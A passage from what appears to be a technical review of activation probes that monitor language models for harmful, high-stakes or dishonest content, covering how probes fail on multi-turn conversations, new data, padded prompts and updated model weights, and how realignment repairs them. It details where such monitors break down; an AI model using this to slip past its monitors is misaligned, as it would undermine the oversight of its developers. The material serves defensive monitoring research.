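Better pooling helped less with multi-turn conversations, which begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The harmless conversations in the test also discuss cybersecurity, so the fair comparison is with short inputs whose harmless examples are questions about security. The rolling attention probe had a class separation of about 2.9 on those short inputs and 1.8 on multi-turn conversations. The running-average probe caught 95% of the malicious conversations, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless ones. One likely reason for the weaker results is that malicious intent can emerge from several turns together without any single passage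 looking harmful. The training data also contained only 41 malicious conversations of this kind. Every false alarm rate for multi-turn conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so the test probably had just 61 harmless ones, and small differences between probes mean little.

Google has since added probes for cyberattacks to public versions of Gemini, and according to the paper, its findings informed that work. The paper also recommends having a probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. When the rolling attention probe passed 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide.

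### Probes for high-stakes interactions

Some probes seem to handle unfamiliar inputs much better. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as those involving medical advice. They trained the probes on about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o and tested them on six datasets from other sources. These include medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and requests to a model that can use software tools. Most of this text was written or spoken by people, though the tool-use data are synthetic.

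The attention probe's AUC fell from more than 0.99 on new messages from GPT-4o to a mean of 0.916 on the six datasets. This is a large loss, equivalent to class separation falling from at least 3.3 to about 2. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 55%. These results can't be fairly compared with those of Google's rolling attention probe, which caught 97% of long harmful inputs while flagging 1.2% of long harmless ones, because the tasks are too different.

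The high-stakes probes nevertheless kept much of their ranking ability on new sources, unlike Google's mean probe on long inputs. Length explains part of the difference. The average input in each of the six datasets had between 23 and 804 tokens, compared with about 99 for the average training message, so the probes were never tested on a change of length like the one in Google's test. The stakes of a conversation are also often spread over the whole text, in which case extra length doesn't dilute the mean. If half of the tokens score 4 and half score −1, the mean is 1.5 at any length. Accordingly, the three best pooling methods all used every token, and the plain mean was nearly as good as attention. Scores were still diluted when the relevant part was short. For example, the score fell when the researchers put a request for ways to harass people after a request for a three-day itinerary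 in Barcelona.

No single method of pooling is best for every task. Reading only the last token consistently did poorly in McKenzie and colleagues' tests. But Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that using the last token worked substantially better than averaging over all tokens. They used a version of GPT-4o and other tasks, such as detecting harassment and factual errors, and they rescaled the activations before averaging, which may account for some of the disagreement.

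The training data probably helped too. GPT-4o wrote the high-stakes and low-stakes messages in pairs that shared a topic and a type of user. In one pair about a school project on the environment, one message concerns illegal dumping by a chemical plant and the other concerns pupils losing interest in composting. The messages also varied in language (English, French, German and Hindi), length, tone and style. When McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on one variant and tested it on another, accuracy hardly changed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, each class came from a different dataset, so a probe could tell the classes apart by style instead of harm.

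They also removed messages in which particular words gave the answer away. This worked only partly, since a classifier based on word counts still got 88.9% of the training messages right. The probe also flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without the word "emergency". But on the six test datasets, a word-based classifier did much worse than the probe, so words alone don't explain the probe's success there.

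Other features of the test made it easier. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers discarded the cases it rated as ambiguous, although real traffic includes such cases. Each test dataset contains both classes, so its AUC doesn't change if a difference in style shifts all its scores by the same amount. The probes did tend to underestimate the stakes on the new datasets. They were weakest on the posts about mental health, where they flagged short fragments without context, such as "Seriously kidding".

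In a five-week student project, Wiryadi (2026) tested the effect of language alone by translating the test datasets into Indonesian, which is absent from the training data, and applying similar probes without retraining them. The mean AUC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. A loss of 0.01 is small compared with the loss from synthetic to natural data, which Wiryadi puts at 6% to 13%. This is encouraging, but a translation keeps the content and structure of the original, so it doesn't test how Indonesian speakers write, what they ask about or which situations they consider serious. The result also covers only one language and one concept, and the training data was in four languages, so a probe trained only on English might lose more.

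### Training on a handful of positive examples

Adding a few examples from the setting where a probe will be used can recover some of the performance lost to distribution shift. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes noticeably with 32 labelled examples from the new datasets, half of them high-stakes. For rare behaviours, even 16 positive examples may be hard to find. For example, a developer might have thousands of honest answers and only three confirmed lies.

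In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on one to ten positive examples. The tasks were to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B in MASK, where the prompt pressures the model to lie. For each task, they compared training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with training on the same few positives and all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK).

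For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK, on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. A simple calculation shows why extra negatives help and why the help is limited. Suppose that a probe uses the difference between the average positive and the average negative activation, and that activations in each class vary along some direction with variance σ². With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the variance of the error in the estimated difference is

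σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋).

Five examples of each class give a variance of 0.4σ². Five positives and 1,750 negatives give about 0.2σ², the same as ten of each. For this kind of probe, adding negatives alone therefore helps at most as much as doubling both classes, because the uncertainty from the few positives remains. Most of Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes are more complicated, but a few positives still provide only limited information about their class.

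Doubling the number of positives with spam emails written by GPT-4o-mini raised AUC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.104, about as much as doubling it with real emails. Ten or twenty times as many synthetic emails made the results worse, perhaps because the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives, though with exceptions.

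The word "reliable" in the title is too strong for rare misbehaviour in deployment, because the gains apply to test cases from the same source as the training examples. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.031. The first three lies a developer confirms are also unlikely to be a random sample of the model's lies, because obvious lies are the easiest to confirm. A developer with few examples will therefore often face a distribution shift as well.

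When a behaviour is rare, even a good probe can raise mostly false alarms. Half of the test cases were positive. AUC and recall do not depend on that proportion, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a lie, and a probe catches half of the lies with a false positive rate of 1%. In a million answers, it flags 50 lies and 9,999 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 200 is correct. The probe is still useful for selecting answers for a slower, more accurate check, but a single alarm is poor evidence that the model lied.

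### Padding of equal length

A probe can also lose accuracy when the instructions before the user's text change. Developers often rewrite these instructions to improve a model's work without changing its weights. If a probe then fails, a natural explanation is that the new instructions changed how the model represents the task. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, using a control that could be useful in most studies of transfer.

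They had Gemma 2 2B assign online comments any of five labels, such as threat or insult, and adapted the prompt in three ways. One used another language model to rewrite the instructions. The other two replaced text with trained vectors, inserted either at the input or in every layer. The weights of Gemma 2 2B stayed the same. The probes predicted the labels from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Their score was an average F1, which measures the overlap between a comment's predicted and correct labels and equals 1 when they match exactly.

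Probes trained with the original prompt scored 0.77 to 0.83 with that prompt, but only 0.16 to 0.73 with the adapted prompts. New probes trained on activations from the adapted prompts scored 0.74 to 0.80. These activations therefore still contained the information, but the old probes could no longer extract it properly.

For the control, Aleksandrov and colleagues lengthened the prompt by an equal amount with padding that had nothing to do with improving the task. They report that this degraded the old probes in a similar way, but give no figure for the loss. The padding also made the model's own labels slightly less accurate. A probe's failure after an adaptation is therefore not evidence that the adaptation changed how the model handles the task, since extra tokens before the comment can be enough to cause the failure.

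The activation measurements suggest one way padding might do this. At layer 6, about 95% of the change from padding, measured by squared length, was the same for every comment. If every activation moves by the same vector v, a linear probe's scores all change by w·v, so the AUC stays the same. But F1 depends on the threshold, so choosing a new threshold for each label might recover part of the measured loss. A shared shift can't be the whole explanation at every depth, because only 48% of the change was shared at layer 18.

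A few tests can narrow down why a probe fails on new inputs. If the AUC is unchanged, the problem is the threshold. If the AUC has fallen but a new probe trained on the new activations does well, the information is still present, and the old probe uses the wrong direction or pools the activations badly. If the new probe also does poorly, the model may not have computed the information, a linear probe may be unable to extract it, or the labels may be wrong. Padding the old inputs, translating them or changing their tone, one change at a time, can then show which difference matters. Aleksandrov and colleagues' probes failed while the model's weights stayed fixed, so a test of a frozen probe after a weight update needs to use the same prompts before and after. Otherwise, a failure caused by a longer system prompt could be mistaken for an effect of the update.

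## How a change in the model's weights can break a probe

When an updated model gets the same prompts as the old one, any change in a frozen probe's scores comes from the update. The probe reduces each activation to one number, its position along w. An update can change these positions by rotating the separating direction, which runs from the average negative activation to the average positive one, away from w. It can also move all activations by the same vector (a translation), or merge the two classes by shrinking the distance between them relative to their spread. A real update may do all of these at once, but each affects AUC, recall and a newly trained probe differently, which makes it possible to tell them apart.

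### Rotation, translation and merging

Suppose the activations of each class follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, and w points from the centre of the negative class to the centre of the positive class. We can reuse the first section's example, where the AUC is 0.90, the centres are 1.81 spreads apart and the midpoint threshold gives a recall of 82%.

If an update rotates the separating direction by 30° without changing the distance between the centres or their midpoint, the distance measured along w shrinks to cos 30° ≈ 0.87 of its old value, or 1.57 spreads. The clouds are round, so the spread of the scores stays the same, and the AUC becomes Φ(1.57/√2) ≈ 0.87. The loss is small because the cosine falls slowly at first. A rotation of 60° would lower the AUC to 0.74, and one of 90° to chance. Beyond 90°, the probe would rank the classes in the wrong order.

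If both clouds instead move by one spread in the direction opposite to w, the AUC is unchanged, but the average positive score is now slightly below the threshold, and recall falls from 82% to 46%. The false positive rate also falls, from 18% to 3%. If the clouds move the other way, recall rises to 97% and the false positive rate to 54%.

| Change | Old probe's AUC | Recall | False positive rate | New probe's AUC |
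|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 82% | 18% | 0.90 |
| Separating direction rotates by 30° | 0.87 | 78% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Both classes move down by one spread | 0.90 | 46% | 3% | 0.90 |
| Classes move 13% closer together | 0.87 | 78% | 22% | 0.87 |

In this table, the old probe gives identical results for the rotation and the merging. As with a shift in the inputs, distinguishing them requires a new probe, trained on enough examples to do well when the signal is intact.

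### Changes that don't affect the score

A separating direction can also rotate by 30° without lowering the old probe's AUC. In the example, suppose that the update leaves the class centres 1.81 spreads apart along w but also moves them 1.05 spreads apart at a right angle to w. The line between the centres is now at 30° to the old one, but the old probe's scores are distributed as before, so its AUC is still 0.90. The old probe captures only 87% of the new distance between the centres, and a new probe that used all of it could reach an AUC of 0.93.

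Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, define the probe-invisible subspace of a set of linear probes as all the directions in which an activation can move without changing any probe's score. For a single probe, these are the directions at right angles to its weight vector w. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions.

Conversely, an update can break a frozen probe without changing what the model computes, as in Elhage and colleagues' example of rotating the entire residual stream. Lee and Kondor prove that, under some technical conditions, if two models give identical output scores, their final-layer activations differ only by an affine transformation (an invertible linear map followed by a translation). Every linear probe on one model's final-layer activations then has a counterpart on the other's that gives the same scores.

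The probe from the first section, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, gives the activation (1.5, 0.5) a score of 1.5. If an update rotates every activation by 90°, this one becomes (−0.5, 1.5), and the frozen probe gives it a score of −3.5. Rotating w by the same angle gives (1, 2) and restores the score to 1.5. If the update then adds (0, 1) to every activation, lowering b by 2 cancels the effect on the score.

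However, developers usually update a model to change its outputs, and most probes read a middle layer, where this theorem doesn't apply. Researchers have to measure how closely real updates resemble an affine transformation.

### Eight successors of four base models

Tsatsos measured both the rotation and the accuracy of the frozen probe. He had trained harmfulness probes on four base models for his comparison with text-only classifiers, and he applied these probes to two successors of each model. One successor is the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other is a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. All the models received the same raw text, split into the same tokens.

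Tsatsos computed the separating direction as the average activation on unsafe XSTest prompts minus the average on safe ones. He also trained a new probe on each successor. In the table, the share of separation kept is the old probe's class separation on the successor divided by the new probe's. If the activations in each class spread equally in every direction, and the old probe separated the classes less well only because of the rotation, this share would equal the cosine of the angle.

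| Successor | Rotation | Old probe, base model (AUC) | Old probe, successor (AUC) | New probe, successor (AUC) | Separation kept | Cosine of the angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 98% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 91% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 88% | 82% |
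| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 90% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 95% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 99% | 96% |

The separating direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the old probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. By the round-cloud calculation, if the classes had stayed as hard to separate as before, an AUC of 0.90 would have fallen to about 0.89 after a 17° rotation and to 0.85 after a 35° rotation.

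The losses were smaller partly because the classes were easier to separate in the successors. On XSTest, every new probe did better than the old probe had done on the base model. For Qwen2.5 14B, the old probe's class separation rose from 1.8 on the base model to about 2.0 on the instruction-tuned successor, where a new probe reached about 2.3.

The old probes on distilled models also kept 6 to 16 percentage points more of the separation than the angle predicted. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at a right angle to the probe's weights. If the clouds were round, that would leave the AUC unchanged but would not raise the share of separation kept above the cosine, because a new probe could make full use of the added distance. If the clouds are wider in the new direction, the new probe gains less. In the earlier example, clouds twice as wide in that direction would let the old probe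 keep 96% of the separation despite the 30° rotation. However, the pattern comes from only four distilled models, and the instruction-tuned models don't show it consistently.

Tsatsos concludes that the size of the rotation does not predict the change in accuracy, but his figures make this a little less clear. Across the eight successors, larger rotations tended to go with worse changes in AUC, with a correlation of −0.78 on XSTest but only −0.37 on OR-Bench. Eight values from four base models can't settle whether there is a weak relation, especially as the uncertainty on most of the changes is larger than the changes. But the angle was clearly a bad way to decide whether a probe still worked, because every probe did, including those on models with a rotation of 35°.

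A rotation of 30° to 35° seems to be a general effect of distillation on these models, not one specific to harmfulness. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. For 35 of them, he split the eight groups of XSTest prompts into two sets of four, in every possible way, and used membership of one set as the label. The other three labels were based on whether a prompt begins with "How", contains a capitalised word after the first, or is longer than the median. After distillation, the safety direction had rotated slightly more than all 35 group directions in three model families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family.

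The results may not carry over to more severe updates. All eight successors come from Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 bases, and all four distilled models were made with the same recipe. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations were almost identical to those of the base models, so Tsatsos couldn't use them to test whether a probe still works after a substantial change. The uncertainty on the XSTest results is also greater than the reported intervals indicate. Tsatsos averaged over eight rounds of training and testing, but any two rounds shared six of their seven groups of training prompts, so the errors are correlated across rounds.

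More importantly for monitoring, Tsatsos used prompt labels, so his results show whether a harmfulness signal survives in the successor models, not how those models behave. An instruction-tuned model refuses many requests that its base model would continue, and the probe's AUC could stay the same despite this change.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports a result on refusal that need not conflict with his, though it seems to at first. The researchers computed a refusal direction in a base model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. When they used it to intervene on the activations of the post-trained model, it had only a limited effect on refusals. The intervention tested whether the direction still controls behaviour, which a probe doesn't require. A probe needs only to correlate with its label, and a direction can go on separating harmful from harmless requests after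 the model has started to use a different one to produce refusals.

### Why the angle can mislead

The angle between two directions depends on how each number in the activations is scaled. Tsatsos divided each number by its standard deviation in the base model. Without this step, the cosine for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math 7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across the eight rounds (angles of 51° to 8°), because a few very large numbers dominated the calculation.

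Even in sensible units, the ordinary cosine between two probes counts every direction equally, including directions along which the activations hardly vary. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart. If the first component of the activations has a standard deviation of 1, the second has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.995, so the probes rank inputs in nearly the same order despite the angle.

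Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with a cosine that takes the variation into account:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. This is the same quantity as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Ying and colleagues trained probes for true and false statements on different datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and tested each probe on the other datasets. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

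They compared datasets within one model, so the weighted cosine may not do equally well across a model update. It also requires a probe trained on the new dataset, so it can't replace collecting labels. But it helps explain how a probe's weights can look very different from those of a newly trained probe while the two give similar scores.

### Translation in released models

The worked example of a translation turns out to be close to what some real updates do. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and applied the frozen probes to updated versions of the models. In their 18 main comparisons, the AUC never changed by more than 0.006. The results at the frozen threshold changed much more in some cases, including these two:

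| Update | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 0.917 to 0.911 | 40% to 79% | 1.0% to 15.1% |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 to 0.973 | 74% to 37% | about 1% to about 0.06% |

We can estimate how far the scores moved by assuming that each class's scores follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation stays the same. From the base model to the chat model, the harmless scores would have risen by about 1.3 standard deviations and the harmful ones by 1.1. From v0.1 to v0.2, both would have fallen by slightly less than one standard deviation. The AUC hardly changed in either update because both classes moved in the same direction by similar amounts. The weights may not explain all of the second result, because v0.2 also changed how the model encodes token positions and how far back its attention reaches.

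The translations are not perfect. Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old scores of harmless prompts to match the mean and standard deviation of the new scores, then calculated the resulting false positive rate. The calculated change was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 57 of 63 cases, and in 17 of the 22 cases in which the rate at least doubled or halved. They found that matching the mean alone was not enough. The calculation uses the new scores of the same prompts, so it explains the changes but does not forecast them.

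Tsatsos's probes show signs of the same problem. At their default threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the distilled models, up from 29% to 42% on the base models. The AUC fell by at most 0.015 on the same data. Someone who reused a probe because its AUC had barely changed could therefore get many more false alarms.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) also provides some evidence about how fine-tuning produces such shifts. It studied LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices whose output is added to that of the model's components. The paper compared the vectors that a LoRA adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example with those it added at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In nearly all cases, the vectors lay along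 almost the same line, with cosines close to 1 or −1. If such a vector has the same length and sign for every input, its immediate effect is the same shift in every activation. If the length depends on the input, the scores also spread out or bunch together, as Shire and Kim observed.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides further evidence of a shared shift. An AI agent could identify the topic of the fine-tuning from information about the average difference in activations between the fine-tuned model and an earlier version. This worked even when the earlier version was the base model, so the difference also included the effects of ordinary chat training. Neither study measured how the shift affects a probe, and even a large shift doesn't change the probe's scores if it is at a right angle to w.

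### Whether the signal survives

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that the frozen probes had lost. A translation can't have caused these losses, because it doesn't change the AUC. In a typical case, then, the classes were still separable after fine-tuning, but the separating direction had moved away from the probe's weights. Some of the worst cases may still include a real loss of signal, which the median would not show.

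Describing activations by their relations to each other can make a probe less sensitive to rotation. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, run a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors, through the model and replace each activation with its angles to the anchors' activations. Rotating the whole space leaves these angles unchanged, so a probe trained on them gives the same scores. Adding the same vector to every activation (a translation) does change the angles, so the method does not automatically correct for it. Bakker and Louizos report that such probes degraded less than standard ones after model updates.

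They also applied the probes to models that other developers had trained independently, which is a much larger change than an update. The probes used the activations before the model answered a multiple-choice question to predict the correct answer. On two-option questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the mean AUC was 0.962 when the probe was trained and tested on the same model and 0.959 after transfer to another. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer wrongly, the mean AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.725. The second group of models did encode the information, since probes trained on them could use it, but the relations between their activations were too different for the old probe to transfer well. A probe can therefore transfer poorly to a model that encodes the information, even when the method allows for a rotation of the whole activation space.

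In a related approach, Leask and Al Moubayed write a probe's weight vector as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations, with little or no loss of performance. Such a probe could be recomputed after an update that rotates the whole activation space. If w = c₁x₁ + … + c₁₀x₁₀, one can run the same ten inputs through the updated model and combine their new activations with the old coefficients to get exactly the rotated w.

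Leask and Al Moubayed describe their probes as invariant to affine transformations in general. They find that, in some cases, simple transformations of parts of the activation space partly explain why a probe transfers poorly from a base model to its fine-tuned version. By their measure, the structure of the space changes less than other methods indicate. This agrees with Duan's finding that new probes recover most of the lost accuracy, and it adds evidence that the change is sometimes partly a simple one. Duan's finding alone doesn't show this, because a new probe can also succeed after a complicated change.

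## Which model updates break which probes, and what repairs them

A probe can keep working after a large change in the activations and fail after a small one, so we have to measure how often ordinary updates break probes. Duan did this in a single-author preprint from June 2026, using two fairly small chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Duan trained probes on the original models, froze them, and tested them on the same prompts before and after each update. A frozen probe is called stale if it has lost accuracy because the model changed.

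### Four kinds of probe and twelve updates

The probes detect four properties:

- Harmfulness: prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset, with labels for harmful and harmless.
- Private data: texts that contain personal information and texts that don't.
- High stakes: synthetic prompts from matched templates, which cover the same topics at high and low stakes.
- Refusal: the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest, so the label describes the prompt, despite the name.

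Each dataset has at most 1,000 examples, 70% of which were available for training. The probes are linear and read the last token of the prompt in its chat template, at layer 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24. Duan trained five versions of each probe on different subsets of the training examples.

Five of the updates are forms of quantisation and seven are forms of LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, U and V, so that the model computes (W + UV)x instead of Wx. In Duan's adapters, U has 16 columns and V has 16 rows. Qwen2.5 7B has activations of 3,584 numbers, so a square weight matrix of that width contains about 12.8 million weights, while U and V together contain about 115,000. The developer can keep UV separate when the model runs or add it to W beforehand, which gives a merged LoRA. The two versions compute the same thing apart from rounding. QLoRA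 trains U and V on top of a model whose weights are quantised to 4 bits.

For each model, Duan trained one adapter on general instructions, one on safety and refusals, and one on rewriting texts to remove personal information. Duan tested each of these three both as a separate adapter and merged into the model's weights. A QLoRA adapter trained on safety data brought the total to seven versions of each model.

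Each cell in the benchmark combines one model, property, update, layer and probe version. The full grid would have 2,880 cells, but three quantisation methods were available only for Qwen, which leaves 2,520. Duan fixed three criteria before the main run. A cell counts only if the probe's AUC on the original model is at least 0.75, which was true of all 2,520. A loss of 0.05 AUC or more is a big drop, and an AUC below 0.70 after the update is an operational failure.

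| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation hardly affected the probes at any layer, but fine-tuning damaged them at most layers. This makes sense, because quantisation is meant to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. With any cut-off for a big drop between 0.03 and 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantised cells show one, compared with more than 35% of cells in each fine-tuned group.

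The number of cells overstates the evidence. The five versions of each probe are nearly identical, and almost the same cells failed under LoRA and merged LoRA (98% overlap). All 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from eight trained adapters, four per model. Duan did retrain the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by no more than 0.024. The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to remain convincing despite these limits, but the gap between LoRA and QLoRA may not be.

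Duan concludes that quantisation is riskier when combined with fine-tuning. However, the only QLoRA adapter was trained on safety data, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data, so the type of data could explain the difference between the two methods. Bakker and Louizos used the same refusal data for both and found no consistent disadvantage for QLoRA. On Qwen2.5 7B, probes trained on XSTest lost 0.048 to 0.058 AUC after QLoRA and 0.051 to 0.081 after LoRA.

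### Why private-data probes fail most often

The property a probe detects mattered nearly as much as the type of update. This table shows median changes in recall, in percentage points.

| Property | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 | −13.8 |
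| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 | −8.7 |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 | −6.9 |
| Refusal (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 | −1.7 |

These shares include the quantised models, which account for a third of the cells but only 16 of the 768 big drops. After fine-tuning alone, 82% to 86% of the private-data cells had a big drop, compared with 8% to 12% of the refusal cells.

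The criterion exaggerates this contrast, because when AUC is close to 1, even a large loss of class separation lowers it only slightly. By the bell-curve conversion, a private-data probe with the median AUC has a class separation of 1.45, and a loss of 0.27 is enough to lower its AUC by 0.05, which counts as a big drop. A refusal probe with the median AUC starts at 3.46 and has to lose 1.23 for the same drop. Private-data probes still lose the largest share of their separation. A probe with the median AUC and the median loss keeps about 69% of its class separation for private data, 88% for harmfulness and high stakes, and 92% for refusal.

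Duan suggests that private data is a narrow feature, which the model represents in low-variance activation directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. Two of the seven fine-tuned conditions also changed how the model handles personal information. Those changes can't fully explain the probes' decline, because private-data probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC after each of the three updates that Duan examined more closely, including safety fine-tuning.

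At a false positive rate of 1%, the private-data probes lost less recall than the harmfulness and high-stakes probes, probably because their recall was already low. If the scores for each class are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.848 gives a recall of only 19% at that rate. The refusal figures are based on very few prompts. XSTest has 450 prompts, so the test split contains about 60 unsafe ones, and a loss of 3.3 points is two prompts. With about 75 safe test prompts, a false positive rate of 1% allows no false positives.

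A monitor with a fixed threshold may do worse than these recall figures suggest, because they assume a given false positive rate and the old threshold may no longer give that rate after an update. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B with LoRA and measured the false positive rates of harmfulness probes whose thresholds had flagged 1% of harmless prompts beforehand. After 25 steps on general instructions, the rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times that target. After 25 steps on each of two safety datasets, it was 21 and 34 times the target, though the dataset with the larger figure shared some text with the test prompts. Longer training on the safety data produced smaller shifts.

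### Realignment, step by step

New probes trained on the updated models' activations recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that Duan's frozen probes had lost, so the updated models usually still represent the property. But training a new probe requires collecting or keeping labelled examples.

Realignment repairs the old probe without labels, by translating the updated model's activations back into the form that the old probe expects.

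1. Run a set of unlabelled prompts through both the old model and the updated one, and record each prompt's two activations at the probe's layer.
2. Find a matrix A that maps each new activation as closely as possible to the old activation for the same prompt.
3. For a new input, compute the updated model's activation x, multiply it by A, and give the result to the frozen probe.

The repaired score is w·(Ax) + b, which equals (Aᵀw)·x + b, so realignment is equivalent to replacing the probe's weights with Aᵀw. For example, if the probe has w = (2, −1) and the update rotates every activation by 90°, turning (1.5, 0.5) into (−0.5, 1.5), the matrix that undoes the rotation has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This gives Aᵀw = (1, 2), the same weights as rotating the probe along with the activations. In a real model, the developer doesn't know the transformation in advance and has to estimate the matrix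 from pairs of old and new activations. The same matrix works for every probe at a given layer, but the developer must either save the old model's activations before the update or keep that model's weights.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, using prompts for the fit that were not in the test data. Of these cells, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them:

| Property | Cells needing repair, of 54 | Cells repaired |
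|---|---|---|
| Private data | 51 | 51 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | 27 |
| High stakes | 24 | 24 |
| Refusal (XSTest) | 9 | 9 |

Duan did not need any of the three more demanding repairs planned for cases where realignment failed: adjusting the scores, training a small classifier on a few labels, and retraining the whole probe.

Duan ran two controls to test whether the pairing of activations matters. The first replaced the fitted matrix with a random rotation. The second shuffled the pairs, so that the fit matched each new activation to the old activation of a different prompt. Both made the probes much worse, so the improvement depends on matching the two models' activations for the same prompt.

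The perfect success rate is partly due to a lenient criterion. A repair counts as a success if it recovers at least half of the lost AUC or brings the AUC above 0.70, and a probe that has fallen from 0.95 to 0.80 meets the second condition before any repair. The AUC values are better evidence. After repair, private-data probes had AUCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original models, and harmfulness probes had AUCs of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Duan reports the best label-free result in each case, so these values may be slightly optimistic.

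Realignment may also work less well on updates larger than Duan's adapters. Shire and Kim describe concurrent work that followed probes through the stages of post-training in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3 4B. In that work, realignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a newly trained one, but the realigned probe sometimes performed worse than the new probe, or even worse than the frozen one.

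### Resetting the threshold

Even when realignment restores the AUC, the old threshold may not work. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the matrix, so Shire and Kim tried ridge regression, which allows any matrix but penalises large entries, and orthogonal Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections. They applied both in 27 before-and-after comparisons in which the frozen probes were not stale by Duan's criteria, and the probes were still not stale after realignment. But the false positive rate at the old threshold differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes.

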